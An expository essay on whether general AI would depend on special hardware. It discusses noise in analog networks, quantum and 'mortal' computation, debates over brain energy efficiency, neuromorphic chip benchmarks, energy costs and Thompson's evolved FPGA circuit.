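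Common kinds of noise have no maximum size. Gaussian noise, which follows the bell curve, is usually small but occasionally large. Maass and Sontag, in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, proved that a network with loops and Gaussian noise can't even tell reliably whether an arbitrarily long string began with a 0. At each step, there is at least a small probability c that the noise erases all information about earlier symbols. After r steps, the first symbol can therefore change the probability of a "yes" by at most (1 − c)ʳ. A network that is right 90% of the time must output "yes" with a probability of at least 0.9 if the string began with a 0 and at most 0.1 if it didn't, a difference of at least 0.8. If c is 0.01, the largest possible difference falls below 0.8 after 23 steps.

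Digital chips are noisy too, but they keep each value so far from the boundary between 0 and 1 that c is extremely small, and their memory can last longer than anyone needs. Maass and Sontag protect networks without loops in a similar way, by multiplying all the weights by a large factor so that noise rarely pushes a unit to the wrong side.

The noise theorems matter for general AI because both neurons and analog chips are noisy. Siegelmann and Sontag conceded that their work may be irrelevant to human thought if neurons are imprecise, as many researchers believe. They also suggested that the imprecision might lie only in what observers can measure. For their work to apply, neurons would then have to be far more precise internally than they appear, which is hard to believe of warm cells full of jostling molecules.

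If the noise is inside the device, a simulator only needs to store each value somewhat more precisely than the noise allows and add random noise of its own. Numbers learned on one analog chip may still be useless on another, but not because infinitely many of their digits matter.

### Would a quantum brain be an exception?

Quantum computers use qubits, which can be in combinations of 0 and 1. An exact description of n qubits generally takes 2ⁿ numbers. An ordinary computer can store these numbers to any chosen accuracy and update them after each operation, so it can compute everything a quantum computer can, though it may take far too long to be practical. Fifty qubits require about a million billion numbers, and each additional qubit doubles the total. Quantum computers would be much faster at some problems, such as finding the factors of very large numbers, but for many others no known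 method gives a large advantage.

If brains relied on quantum computing, a general AI modelled on them might need quantum hardware to run at a useful speed, which would make it type-bound. It might also be hard to back up, since the laws of physics prevent anyone from copying an unknown quantum state.

No accepted experimental evidence shows that brains compute in this way. Quantum effects occur in all chemistry, including the brain's, but a quantum computer must keep many particles in a delicate joint state long enough to calculate with them. Engineers work hard to shield such states from heat and other disturbances, whereas the brain is warm and wet. Neuroscientists generally explain signals between neurons by ordinary chemistry and electricity.

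According to Siegelmann and Sontag, the physicist Roger Penrose argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) that physical processes at the quantum level may lead to computations that the Church–Turing thesis does not cover. A standard quantum computer would not be enough, because ordinary computers can simulate one. His proposal requires a physical process that no program can simulate, and the brain would have to use it. Neither requirement has experimental support.

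### Must a mind be inseparable from its body?

Some researchers accept that a computer could simulate a brain but doubt that ordinary software is the way to general AI. Ororbia and Friston (2023), in *Mortal Computation*, argue that general AI may require computation that is inseparable from the hardware carrying it out. They do not think quantum computing would be enough, since its programs would still be separate from the machine.

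One of their reasons is efficiency, since such hardware would save energy. The others concern the nature of intelligence. In their view, living things behave intelligently because they have to keep themselves alive. An organism must hold quantities such as its temperature within narrow limits, and it perceives, learns and even changes its structure to do so. They also draw on research on embodied cognition, the theory that an organism's body shapes how it thinks. When people remember an experience, for example, they partly reactivate the brain systems they use for perception and movement.

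Ororbia and Friston express this mathematically with a quantity called variational free energy:

F = KL( q(o) ‖ p(o | m) ) − log p(m)

Here o is the state of the organism's surroundings, q is the organism's estimate of them, and m is the state of its boundary with them, including its senses and means of acting. The first term measures how far q is from the best estimate the organism could make given m. The second term is large when the boundary is in a state improbable for a healthy organism of its kind, such as being badly overheated. An organism can lower F by improving its estimate or by acting to change its situation. Learning and bodily growth also lower F, but more slowly.

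Ororbia and Friston concede that anyone can simulate a mortal computer "by simply solving the equations of motion", which an ordinary computer can do to any accuracy we choose. Unless the simulation would lack the intelligence of the original, their argument doesn't show that general AI needs special hardware.

Functionalists would deny that general intelligence is impossible on ordinary computers. They believe that a mental state is defined by its causes and effects, not by the material it is made of. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) traces the computational form of this view to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Functionalists reject the premise that an intelligent system has to maintain itself physically. A program could have a limited energy budget and a boundary to defend, and its owner could delete it if it failed.

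I think the functionalist's reply succeeds here, because general AI means doing intellectual tasks, and the results of those tasks are mostly information. A simulated storm leaves the floor dry, but a simulated mathematician's proof is as good as any other, and anyone can check it.

A body might still be necessary for acquiring some kinds of knowledge. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) describes the strong claim that physical limits and metabolic demands are part of what intelligence is, and notes that this claim has critics. It also describes the more moderate claim that bodily experience provides ways of thinking that a system can't acquire from language alone. The moderate claim may well be true, but it is about what a system learns from, not which chip it runs on. A developer could train a model with cameras, robots or simulated worlds, store what it learned as ordinary weights,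 and copy them to a second robot with the same kind of body.

The existing mortal computers that Ororbia and Friston describe are a long way from general intelligence. One is the homeostat, an electromechanical device by the British cyberneticist Ross Ashby, which tried different settings until it brought a quantity back within its limits. Another is a culture of living neurons that learned to play the video game Pong. Language models have become much more capable since 2023 without anything like a metabolism. This makes a metabolism look less necessary than it did, though it doesn't prove that language models will reach general intelligence.

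Even if Ororbia and Friston are right, their general AI might be less tied to one device than the name "mortal" implies. Their informal definition of a mortal computer requires designers to develop the hardware and software together. That alone would make the system type-bound, so a second machine of the same design might run the same program. The system would be device-bound only if its knowledge also depended on the individual machine. Ororbia and Friston assume this when they write that the knowledge ceases to exist when the hardware fails.

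### Bennett's case against software minds

Bennett's objection to software minds is more general. He compares the idea of a software mind in a hardware body to René Descartes's view that an immaterial mind controls the body through the pineal gland. He argues that all software is physical, so the "immortal" computations that Hinton contrasts with mortal ones do not exist.

A functionalist can agree that every running program is physical but deny that this makes software minds a flawed idea. A poem always exists in some physical form, such as ink or sound, but it can survive the burning of one book because the same words exist elsewhere. Bennett also uses "mortal" more broadly than Hinton, who applies it to computations that depend on the peculiarities of one device. Bennett applies it to any embodied computation, which includes Kimi K3 on every server that runs it.

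Bennett's alternative theory does not favour special hardware. He describes a task by its inputs and correct outputs, and compares this to functionalist explanations of the mind. He argues that a system learns best if it chooses the least specific rule that fits all its examples. If the examples are 2, 4 and 6, "even numbers" is less specific than "even numbers below 10". How well a system can do this depends partly on its vocabulary, the set of facts that its physical form allows it to represent.

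Bennett concludes that general AI will be "safer, but more limited" than theorists have assumed, because the best possible performance would generally require an unlimited vocabulary and every physical system has a finite one. This limit applies to brains as well as computers, so while it may rule out an ideal reasoner, it gives no reason to think an ordinary computer must fall short of a capable human.

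### Intelligence and consciousness

Other arguments for special hardware concern consciousness, meaning whether a system feels anything. Futurism's *Neuroscientist* reports the views of Christof Koch, whom it describes as president and chief scientist of the Allen Institute for Brain Science. Koch argues that whether a machine is conscious depends on the causal powers of its physical parts, so even a complete simulation of a human brain on ordinary chips would not be conscious. He says the same of any AI on such a chip, "however intelligent it might behave", which leaves open the possibility of a highly intelligent machine that feels nothing. The article begins by claiming that researchers will never achieve general AI on conventional computers, but the statements it quotes from Koch are about consciousness.

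Kleiner reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He starts from the functionalist idea that feeling pain is carrying out a certain computation, so every creature that can feel pain can carry it out. If this computation were an ordinary program, all these creatures would have to be able to perform the operations of some instruction set. Kleiner assumes that at least one conscious animal can't, because nobody could program it. He concludes that the computation isn't an ordinary program. Since programming languages can express everything a Turing machine does, it can't be a Turing computation either, and Kleiner classes it as mortal.

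This argument seems to prove too much. A simple adding circuit can't run programs, so by the same reasoning, the computation shared by everything that adds would not be a program. Yet a laptop adds by running one. A functionalist should reject the premise that a creature must support an instruction set to do what a program does.

Kleiner allows for something like this reply. He says an ordinary program might still be able to realise a mortal computation, and that his result therefore doesn't prove such programs can't be conscious. He also separates the question of which computation a system carries out from that of which functions a Turing machine can compute. Only the second question matters for a system's abilities. If a program gives the same answers as a conscious person, it can do the same intellectual work, whether or not it is conscious.

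## Would brain-like chips be needed to make general AI affordable?

Even if an ordinary computer could run a general AI, the chips and electricity might cost more than its work was worth. Some engineers think digital chips waste so much energy that only brain-like ones could bring the cost down far enough. If they are right, a general AI would be type-bound in practice.

### From 20 watts to a new kind of chip

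The argument for brain-like chips begins with the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts. It uses only 5% more energy on demanding tasks than at rest, according to a review by the neuroscientist Sharna Jamadar and her colleagues, reported in Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025). An accelerator in a data centre can draw about a kilowatt, and even the smaller set-ups for Kimi K3 use around 16 of them. One instance therefore uses as much power as several hundred brains, although it can serve many people at once.

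Much of a digital chip's energy goes on moving data, because the chip keeps a model's weights in memory and has to fetch them whenever it uses them. Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, estimates the cost for a network as large as the brain. He assumes 10¹⁵ bits of weights, 3 centimetres between memory and processor, and 10⁻¹⁹ joules to move one bit by one nanometre:

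10¹⁵ bits × 10⁻¹⁹ J per bit per nm × 3 × 10⁷ nm = 3,000 J

This is the energy to use every weight once, so using them all 100 times a second would take 300 kilowatts. A brain avoids most of this traffic because its synapses, the junctions between neurons, both store the strength of each connection and apply it. Only the neurons' signals have to travel, and a brain has about 10,000 times as many synapses as neurons.

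Chip designers can copy this arrangement by placing small blocks of memory beside the circuits that do the arithmetic, as digital neuromorphic chips do. They can save more by letting physics do the arithmetic. In an analog device called a crossbar, input wires run in one direction and output wires cross them at right angles. Each crossing has an adjustable conductance, which serves as a weight. The current in output wire j is then

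Iⱼ = Σᵢ Gᵢⱼ Vᵢ

where Vᵢ is the voltage on input wire i and Gᵢⱼ the conductance where the two wires cross. If two inputs carry 0.2 and 0.1 volts, and the conductances are 3 and 5 microsiemens, the output wire carries 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 microamps. The device has multiplied and added without fetching a weight from anywhere.

Analog arithmetic takes much more energy when it has to be precise. A current consists of separate charge carriers, such as electrons, and if N of them take part, their number varies at random by roughly √N. To distinguish 2ᵇ levels, a device needs √N to be about 2ᵇ, so N must be about 4ᵇ, and each additional bit of precision quadruples the energy. Eight bits take about 65,000 carriers, and Cannell estimates that digital multipliers become the better choice near this precision. He also cites research suggesting that a network needs 5 to 8 bits per weight during training but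 far fewer afterwards, so analog chips should suit running a model better than training one.

The argument concludes that affordable general AI needs chips like these, since ordinary ones spend most of their energy on work that a brain avoids. But a data centre can avoid much of that work too. It can fetch a weight once and use it for many requests, so the energy per request is

E = W/n + A

where W is the energy for fetching the weights, n the number of requests that share them, and A the energy that each request needs for itself. With a thousand copies of the network running together, Cannell's 300 kilowatts comes to 300 watts per copy. The saving has limits, because each request has its own working state to fetch. Still, brain-like chips have their greatest advantage when a chip serves one user at a time, as it might in a robot or a phone.

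### Are brains close to the limits of physics?

Cannell also makes a much more disputed claim, that brains use almost as little energy as physics allows. If that is true, any machine that does a brain's work using the same amount of power would have to be built much like a brain.

Cannell starts from Landauer's limit, the least energy a device must give off as heat when it erases one bit. The limit is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature, or about 0.02 electronvolts at room temperature (an electronvolt is the energy an electron gains when it crosses one volt). He argues that reliable signals need more, between 0.1 and 1 electronvolt. He then treats a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which must use this much energy for every bit that passes. This gives 0.1 to 1 watt for all the brain's wiring, and he estimates that the synapses need a similar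 amount. Since he puts the brain's actual consumption at about 10 watts, he concludes that the brain is within roughly a factor of ten of the limit for its size.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, by the pseudonymous forum member DaemonicSigil, disputes each step of the argument. A device can store a bit with a large amount of energy for reliability and recover most of it when it erases the bit, so only the original 0.02 electronvolts must become heat. Physics also doesn't require a brain's multiplications to be analog. Cannell's analog method needs about 6,000 electronvolts for an 8-bit multiplication, whereas the minimum for a digital one is less than 0.32 electronvolts. Moving a bit has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

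Cannell replied that he meant only conventional computers, which turn the energy of their signals into heat. Reversible computers, which would recover that energy, may never be practical at room temperature. He agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation". This is a considerable concession, because his claim then depends on what engineers can build as well as on thermodynamics.

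His account of wires also ran into trouble on its own terms. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* describes a contest for the best technical criticism of his essay. One winner, spxtr, considered a signal of 1 watt entering 100 metres of thick coaxial cable. Less than a tenth of the power comes out at the far end, and the rest becomes heat. The most information that the cable can carry is

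C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

where B is the range of frequencies available, S the power of the signal that arrives and N the power of the noise. With B at 5 gigahertz and ordinary thermal noise, C is about 160 billion bits a second. The loss then works out at about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, a femtojoule being 10⁻¹⁵ joules. Cannell's supposed minimum was about 10.

This result refutes a minimum that was meant to hold for wires in general, but it doesn't tell engineers how to build a better chip, because a thick cable can't replace the wires in one. Another winner, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, explained what was probably wrong with the tiles. When a transistor raises the voltage at one end of a short wire, the voltage rises along the whole wire almost at once. The wire never copies a bit from one tile to the next, so Landauer's limit doesn't apply to each nanometre of it.

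The contest's organiser began with much sympathy for Cannell's view. In *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, the organiser found DaemonicSigil's appeal to reversible computing unconvincing. By the end, the organiser considered the tile model "likely invalid" but still thought many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs were sensible. The organiser is a self-described layman, but the cable calculation is easy to check.

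Physicists also disagree about how energy-efficient the brain is. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel thinks it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near Landauer's limit, and mentions biological systems that use billions of molecules to communicate about 5 bits. David Wolpert's view is closer to Cannell's. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), he presumes that evolution has highly optimised the brain's energy use because it is so large, and reports that physicists regard reversible computing as a non-starter.

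This dispute has only limited bearing on the cost of general AI, because neither side's position implies that a general AI has to run on 10 watts. Cannell argues that only brain-like hardware can run a brain-sized network on that much power, while his critics argue that quite different hardware might do so as well. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* doubted that hardware as efficient as the brain has to come first, and expected the first step to be algorithms with brain-like abilities.

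Cannell forecasts that the first general AI will run on GPUs. If we knew the brain's remaining secrets, he writes, about 1,000 GPUs could train and run about 1,000 brain-sized agents. Training would take a month or less and cost about $1 million, and each agent would use a kilowatt or less. He expects neuromorphic chips to reduce each agent's power use to about 10 watts "eventually".

### A language model on Loihi 2

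There are fewer measurements of brain-like chips than predictions about them. In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran a language model with 370 million parameters on Loihi 2, Intel's neuromorphic research chip. The chip is digital, and its 120 small cores each have their own memory and send messages only when they have a nonzero value to send.

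The team chose a model that avoids ordinary matrix multiplication. Most of its weights can only be a positive value, its negative or zero, so the chip mainly has to add and subtract. The team converted an existing GPU version of the model by rounding its numbers to formats that Loihi 2 supports, and put each of the model's 24 blocks on a separate chip.

The table compares the result with Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU, and its Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and other devices. All figures are for one request at a time and a text of 16,000 tokens.

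| Model and hardware | Tokens written per second | Energy per token written | Tokens read per second | Energy per token read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converted model (370 million parameters), Loihi 2 | 41.5 | 0.405 J | 6,632 | 3.7 mJ |
| Same model before conversion, H100 | 13.5 | 9.8 J | 84,600 | 0.9 mJ |
| Transformer (370 million), H100 | 20.9 | 8.2 J | 60,500 | 3.8 mJ |
| Qwen transformer (500 million), Jetson | 12.6 | 1.2 J | 3,617 | 5.3 mJ |

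When generating text, Loihi 2 was three times as fast as the H100 running the same model and used about a twenty-fourth of the energy. It used about a third of the energy the Jetson did, or about half at shorter lengths. But when processing a long prompt, the H100 was nearly 13 times as fast as Loihi 2 and used a quarter of the energy.

The reversal occurs because a model has to generate tokens one after another but can process many prompt tokens at once. When an H100 generates a single answer, it fetches all the weights for each token and leaves most of its circuits idle. When it processes a prompt, it uses each fetched weight for many tokens. Generating answers for many users together also reuses the weights, so the twenty-fourfold advantage would shrink or disappear in a busy data centre. The comparison is fair for a device with one user, which is mainly how Abreu and colleagues, some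 of whom work for Intel, present it.

The test also used almost seven times as much energy as the team had estimated from measurements on one chip. The estimate was 59 millijoules per token written, but the full set of 24 chips used 405, partly because of communication between chips. That total excludes the layers that convert tokens to and from the model's internal numbers, which did not yet run on Loihi 2. The team expects further optimisation to bring the total back towards the first estimate.

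The model is weak. On six language tests, the original version averages 39.6%, against 41.1% for a transformer of the same size and 51.1% for the Qwen model, which had better training. Kimi K3 is also more than 7,000 times larger. With all its layers on chips, the Loihi version would need 31 chips, or one for every 12 million parameters. At that density, K3 would need more than 200,000. Intel's largest system has 1,152 chips and room for 128 billion connections, so K3 would fill about 22 such systems even if every connection were used. Keeping all the weights beside a chip's circuits saves the energy of moving them but takes a great deal of silicon.

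Later analog results are further from general AI, and most are less direct evidence. In June 2026, researchers estimated that an oscillator chip could generate an image using 23 microjoules, about a hundredth of the energy digital methods needed. The images were small pictures of handwritten digits and clothes, and the energy estimate was based on a design rather than measurements of a finished chip.

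### Unconventional AI and Un-0

Investors have still put a lot of money into the idea. Naveen Rao, a chip designer with a doctorate in computational neuroscience, founded the American company Unconventional AI in September 2025 with Michael Carbin of MIT, Sara Achour of Stanford and the circuit designer MeeLan Lee. *80년 컴퓨팅의 규칙을 깨다* (최, 2026), a Korean profile based partly on an interview with Rao, reports that the company raised $475 million in its first funding round in December 2025, at a valuation of $4.5 billion. Rao invested $10 million himself.

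The company aims to cut AI's energy use a thousandfold. Rao finds it "embarrassing" that engineers use megawatts for what a brain does with 20 watts. He argues that learning in nature never relied on numbers, and that a silicon circuit could likewise use its own physics directly. The company compares this to a wind tunnel, where engineers blow real air over a car instead of calculating how the air would move.

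Its first model, Un-0, came out in June 2026. Unconventional AI's *Un-0* describes an image generator based on Kuramoto dynamics, a mathematical model of oscillators that influence one another's rhythm. In its usual form, the rule is

dθᵢ/dt = ωᵢ + Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)

where θᵢ is the phase of oscillator i, meaning how far it has got through its cycle, ωᵢ is its natural speed, and Kᵢⱼ is the strength with which oscillator j pulls it. Un-0 starts the oscillators at random phases and lets them pull on one another until they settle into a pattern, which another part of the model decodes into an image. Training has to find values that make the patterns decode into good pictures.

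In a physical chip, the oscillators would follow such a rule just by being connected. A digital computer has to calculate how much each phase changes over a short interval, update all the phases and repeat. If 1,000 oscillators all influence one another, each step takes about a million sine calculations. Unconventional AI hopes to avoid this waste.

The thousandfold energy saving claimed for Un-0, a startup's image-generating model, is still a target because the hardware it is designed for does not yet exist. Live Science's *Startup's 'oscillator-based' AI technology could be 1,000 times more energy efficient* describes Un-0 as using physical oscillators, but The Next Web explains that the model runs on a software simulation of that hardware. The Next Web also reports the company's claim that the results are comparable to those of leading image generators such as Stable Diffusion. The models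 the company has released produce images of 32 by 32 and 64 by 64 pixels, much smaller than people usually make with Stable Diffusion, so outsiders can't yet check whether the method works as well at full size.

Unconventional AI is still developing its chips, according to SiliconANGLE's *Unconventional AI debuts oscillator-based Un-0 model series* (2026). In October 2026 it agreed to buy NeuReality, an Israeli chip company, to speed up that work (Nellis, *Unconventional AI buys Israeli chip startup NeuReality to speed product development*, 2026).

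A model designed for special hardware can exist first as an ordinary file. Anyone can download Un-0's weights and code, for example, and run them on a digital computer. The Loihi model also existed on GPUs first. Manufacturing a chip is slow and expensive, so a company wants to know that a method works before it commits to a design, and simulation is the cheapest way to find out. A developer of brain-like general AI would probably start with a simulation too, and that simulation might be the first copy to reach human ability.

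Simulation would fail if it were too expensive to run at the necessary size. A program that draws pictures of 4,096 pixels is cheap to simulate even if the simulation wastes 99.9% of its energy. The same waste in a general AI could be a serious obstacle, depending on the price of energy.

### What the energy would cost

Electricity is a small part of the price of computing. Hyperstack's $64 an hour for 32 chips comes to $2 per chip. If each chip draws a kilowatt, including its share of cooling, and electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the power accounts for 10 cents of those $2, or 5%. A critic in the discussion of Cannell's essay similarly guessed that energy made up less than 10% of the cost. If energy's share is s and a new chip cuts energy use by a factor of k while everything else stays the same, the cost falls to

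1 − s + s/k

of what it was. With s at 5% and k at 1,000, the customer still pays 95% of the old price. To make AI much cheaper, a brain-like chip would also have to do more work for each dollar spent on manufacturing it.

The formula leaves out some savings. Cooler chips need simpler buildings, and designers could pack them more closely. Rao's main point is about the supply of electricity, not its price. He told a conference in April 2026 that raising power generation by 10% to 20% would take twenty years. 최 cites forecasts that AI will need hundreds of gigawatts more within ten years, while the whole United States has a capacity of about 1,000 gigawatts. If a data centre can't get more power at any price, a chip that does a thousand times as much work with the same power is extremely valuable.

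But a shortage of this kind would hardly prevent the first general AI, though it limits how many can run. Cannell's figure of 300 kilowatts for moving a brain-sized network's weights is 0.03% of a one-gigawatt data centre's supply. Renting 1,000 chips to hold that network would cost about $17.5 million a year at Hyperstack's price, and Unconventional AI's first funding round would cover that for 27 years. The rent would be far too high for an office assistant, but a large company or a government would pay it for the first general AI, even if only to study it.

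Rao's own comparison leads to a similar result. If a brain-like chip could run a general AI on 20 watts and ordinary accelerators needed a thousand times as much power, they would draw 20 kilowatts. That is enough to run about 20 chips, which would rent for about $40 an hour, less than many skilled workers cost. Energy use would rule out ordinary chips only if the gap were much larger. At a factor of a million, the AI would need 20,000 chips and cost about $350 million a year. A government might still run one copy, but the AI would be too expensive for ordinary work.

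No measurement suggests a million-fold gap. Loihi 2's largest advantage over the H100 was a factor of about 24, with a single user. Brains may use a method so unlike today's networks that GPUs would be far worse at running it, but then engineers would need to discover the method as well as build the chip.

### One graphics card or a thousand?

These calculations assume that a general AI needs about as much hardware as Cannell expects. Byrnes (2023) thinks it could need far less. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he gives a 75% probability that one gaming computer with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card could run a human-level AI at human speed. By "human-level" he means as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann. But his estimate is for a system that its developers, or the AI itself, have already spent a few years making more efficient.

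Byrnes bases his estimate on how much computing a brain does. Joseph Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy estimated in a report that the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, and allowed 1 to 100 arithmetic operations per spike. Byrnes prefers the lower part of these ranges. He assumes at most 10¹⁴ spikes a second across all synapses and one operation per spike, so 10¹⁴ operations a second should be enough, which is roughly what the graphics card can do.

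Byrnes thinks even this is too high, because an AI doesn't have to simulate neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers with vastly less work than it would need to simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them. He would reduce the estimate by perhaps a factor of 100, though he admits he offers no justification for that number. But the median of 108 forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus was that an AI would need 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, 3,000 times his figure.

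Byrnes and Cannell differ most about memory. Cannell multiplies 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses by 5 bits each and gets 10¹⁵ bits, or 125 terabytes. By his estimate, holding that much takes about 1,000 GPUs, even though one has enough processing speed. Byrnes argues that what a person has learned would fit into at most 10¹¹ bits, or 12.5 gigabytes, because the brain has far more synapses than bits of learned information. That would fit in the memory of one RTX 4090.

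Kimi K3's file of 1.56 terabytes is about 125 times larger than Byrnes's figure and 80 times smaller than Cannell's. If a somewhat better model of K3's size turned out to be a general AI, Cannell's figure would be far too high as a minimum. Byrnes's could still be right, because early systems may store their knowledge inefficiently. Byrnes and Cannell also both convert the activity of synapses into computer operations, and a commenter on the *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* considers the two quantities fundamentally incomparable. A computer operation is exactly defined, but it is unclear which parts of a synapse's activity are useful computation. Such estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand, so they can't show that one graphics card is enough, though they do make it hard to claim that a whole data centre of ordinary chips would be too little.

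Byrnes also considers the objection that the first general AI will be so inefficient that it barely runs on the world's largest cluster, whatever later versions need. He thinks this is an open question, because researchers try many more ideas on small clusters than on huge ones. A university group might find a method that learns much faster and improve it on the machines it already has. If so, the first general AI would run on whatever common chips those machines use.

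### Cheaper eventually, or needed first?

Brain-like chips could become the cheapest way to run general AI even if the first one doesn't need them. Estimates of their advantage are mostly guesswork. In an online discussion of whether governments could control who runs a general AI, one participant would be surprised if custom hardware made such a system more than 100 times faster than other leading AI companies' hardware would, and would bet on less than 10 times. Another replied that unusual hardware might change energy use by many orders of magnitude but would probably matter less in other respects, and put the probability of an overwhelming speed-up from quantum computing below 5%. The second participant stressed that these views were based on very little research.

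Once general AI is a business, even a tenfold difference in cost could decide which chips companies use. A company that pays $4 an hour for work that costs its rival $40 can undercut the rival and still make a profit. Nearly everyone might then move to the cheaper chips within a few years, much as bitcoin miners moved from graphics cards to custom chips. Programs adapted to the new design might run poorly on anything else, so later general AIs could be strongly type-bound even if the first was not.

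The first general AI will have no others to compete with, so its developer needs only enough money to run it once, even at a cost that would ruin an ordinary business. It would depend on special chips only if ordinary accelerators were too expensive even for the richest companies and governments, and if someone had already manufactured suitable chips despite the hardware lottery.

Brain-like chips could be needed if general AI came from a method that learns continuously from experience and gains far more from analog hardware than language models do. The gap would most likely appear in training, because training a language model takes vastly more computing than running it for one user. But analog chips are less suited to training if Cannell is right about the precision that learning needs. A developer could also train the system once on digital chips, at great expense, and then move it to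 cheaper brain-like ones.

If the first general AI runs on ordinary accelerators before anyone adapts it to a special chip, its owner will have a digital file that can still be copied and used afterwards. If the system instead acquires its abilities on analog chips, it may be tied to those particular chips, and there may be no such file.

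## What happens when a network learns on one particular chip?

Even when a network learns on an analog chip, its learned settings are numbers that anyone can save in a file. Whether the file works on a second chip depends on how the first chip's flaws affect the calculation and whether the network learned with those flaws present.

### Where analog errors come from

A crossbar stores weights as conductances in the cells where its wires cross, and the currents through those cells do the arithmetic. A conductance can't be negative, so designers usually represent each weight as the difference between the conductances of two cells. Converters turn digital inputs into voltages, and other converters turn the resulting currents back into digital numbers for the next step.

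*Analog Foundation Models* (Büchel, Chalas and colleagues, 2025) describes the errors that this process introduces. To store a weight, the chip's controller adjusts a cell, measures its conductance, and repeats until the conductance is close to the target. This removes most of the variation between devices, since the controller keeps adjusting cells that respond weakly. A small random error called programming noise remains, and it stays the same until the cell is rewritten.

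Other errors change over time. Read noise makes a cell's current fluctuate from one moment to the next. Conductances also drift, most notably in phase-change memory, where they fall after programming. Temperature affects conductances too, and the resistance of the wires reduces the voltage that reaches distant cells.

Engineers can correct some of this by measuring the consistent error on each output wire and compensating for it. Calibration can't remove programming noise, which differs randomly from cell to cell, or errors that change after the measurement. More precise circuits would help, but they need more area and energy, so any affordable analog chip will have flaws of its own.

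### The same numbers on two chips

Suppose a network has only two weights, which should be 1.0 and −0.5, so that the input (1, 1) gives 0.5. The cells of chip A don't quite do what their settings specify. The first multiplies its stored value by a gain of 0.8 and the second by 1.3. If s₁ and s₂ are the stored values, g₁ and g₂ the gains, and x₁ and x₂ the inputs, the output is

y = g₁s₁x₁ + g₂s₂x₂

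An engineer who stores the ideal values on chip A gets 0.8 − 0.65 = 0.15 for the input (1, 1), which is far too low.

Training on the chip itself can fix this. After each example, a training program compares the measured output with the correct one and adjusts the stored values to reduce the error. For the input (1, 0), chip A at first gives 0.8 instead of 1.0, so the program raises s₁. If it adds half the error each time, s₁ goes from 1.0 to 1.1, then 1.16, then 1.196, and settles at 1.25, because 1.25 × 0.8 = 1.0. In the same way, s₂ settles at about −0.385. The program doesn't have to measure the gains, because it adjusts the stored values using only the errors the gains cause.

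Chip B has the same design, but its gains are 1.2 and 0.9. With the values from chip A, its effective weights are 1.5 and −0.346, so its output for (1, 1) is about 1.15.

| Stored values | Output on chip A | Output on chip B |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal weights: 1.0 and −0.5 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Learned on chip A: 1.25 and −0.385 | 0.50 | 1.15 |

On chip B, the trained values perform worse than the ideal ones would. They correct for chip A's flaws, which chip B doesn't have, and don't correct for chip B's. In general, a weight that acts as w on chip A acts as w × g_B/g_A on chip B, so the flaws of both chips affect the copy.

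An engineer can easily fix this by measuring all four gains and multiplying each stored value by g_A/g_B. The stored values become 0.833 and −0.556, and chip B then works perfectly. The network really learned the effective weights, 1.0 and −0.5, which can be moved to any chip whose gains someone has measured.

The remedy fails when a list of gains doesn't adequately describe the chip. For example, cells may influence their neighbours, or respond differently to weak and strong signals. A network trained on such a chip may depend on effects that nobody has measured or even knows about.

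### Thompson's circuit

In a famous experiment in the 1990s, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used a program to design a circuit by trial and error on a real chip, without simulation. The chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections the user sets by loading a file. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes the experiment.

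The circuit had to distinguish two tones, at 1 and 10 kilohertz, by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. The program could use a 10-by-10-cell corner of the chip, but no clock or other timing component. Many people thought this was impossible because each cell reacts within five nanoseconds, while one cycle of even the faster tone lasts 20,000 times as long.

A string of 1,800 bits specified each candidate circuit. The program began with 50 random strings. It loaded each onto the chip in turn, played ten half-second tones, and scored the circuit by how much its average output differed between the two frequencies. To make the next generation, the program kept the best string and produced 49 others by combining and slightly altering the more successful ones.

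None of the first 50 circuits could do the task. After 220 generations, the best one mostly copied its input to its output. The output looked perfect by generation 3,500, though rare faults persisted until about generation 4,100. Thompson stopped at generation 5,000, after two to three weeks.

Thompson then held the outputs of as many cells constant as he could without affecting the result, and found that only 32 of the 100 mattered. Some of the 32 had no connected path to the circuit's output, yet the circuit worked less well when he held their outputs constant. He suggested that they affected neighbouring cells through the power supply or through electromagnetic coupling.

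An FPGA is a digital chip, but its transistors behave digitally only if designers follow certain rules, which Thompson's program could break. So a system can become device-bound even on digital hardware if its training can make it rely on the transistors' non-digital behaviour. Ordinary training on a GPU can't do this, because it changes only the weights, not how the transistors work.

To see how much the circuit depended on its location, Thompson loaded the final 50 strings onto a different part of the same chip. The best circuit's score fell by about 7%, but another of the 50 came within 0.1% of a perfect score. After 100 more generations, which took roughly seven hours at about five seconds per test, the program had a perfect circuit again. An exact copy of the circuit's 1,800 bits also worked less well on another chip of the same model.

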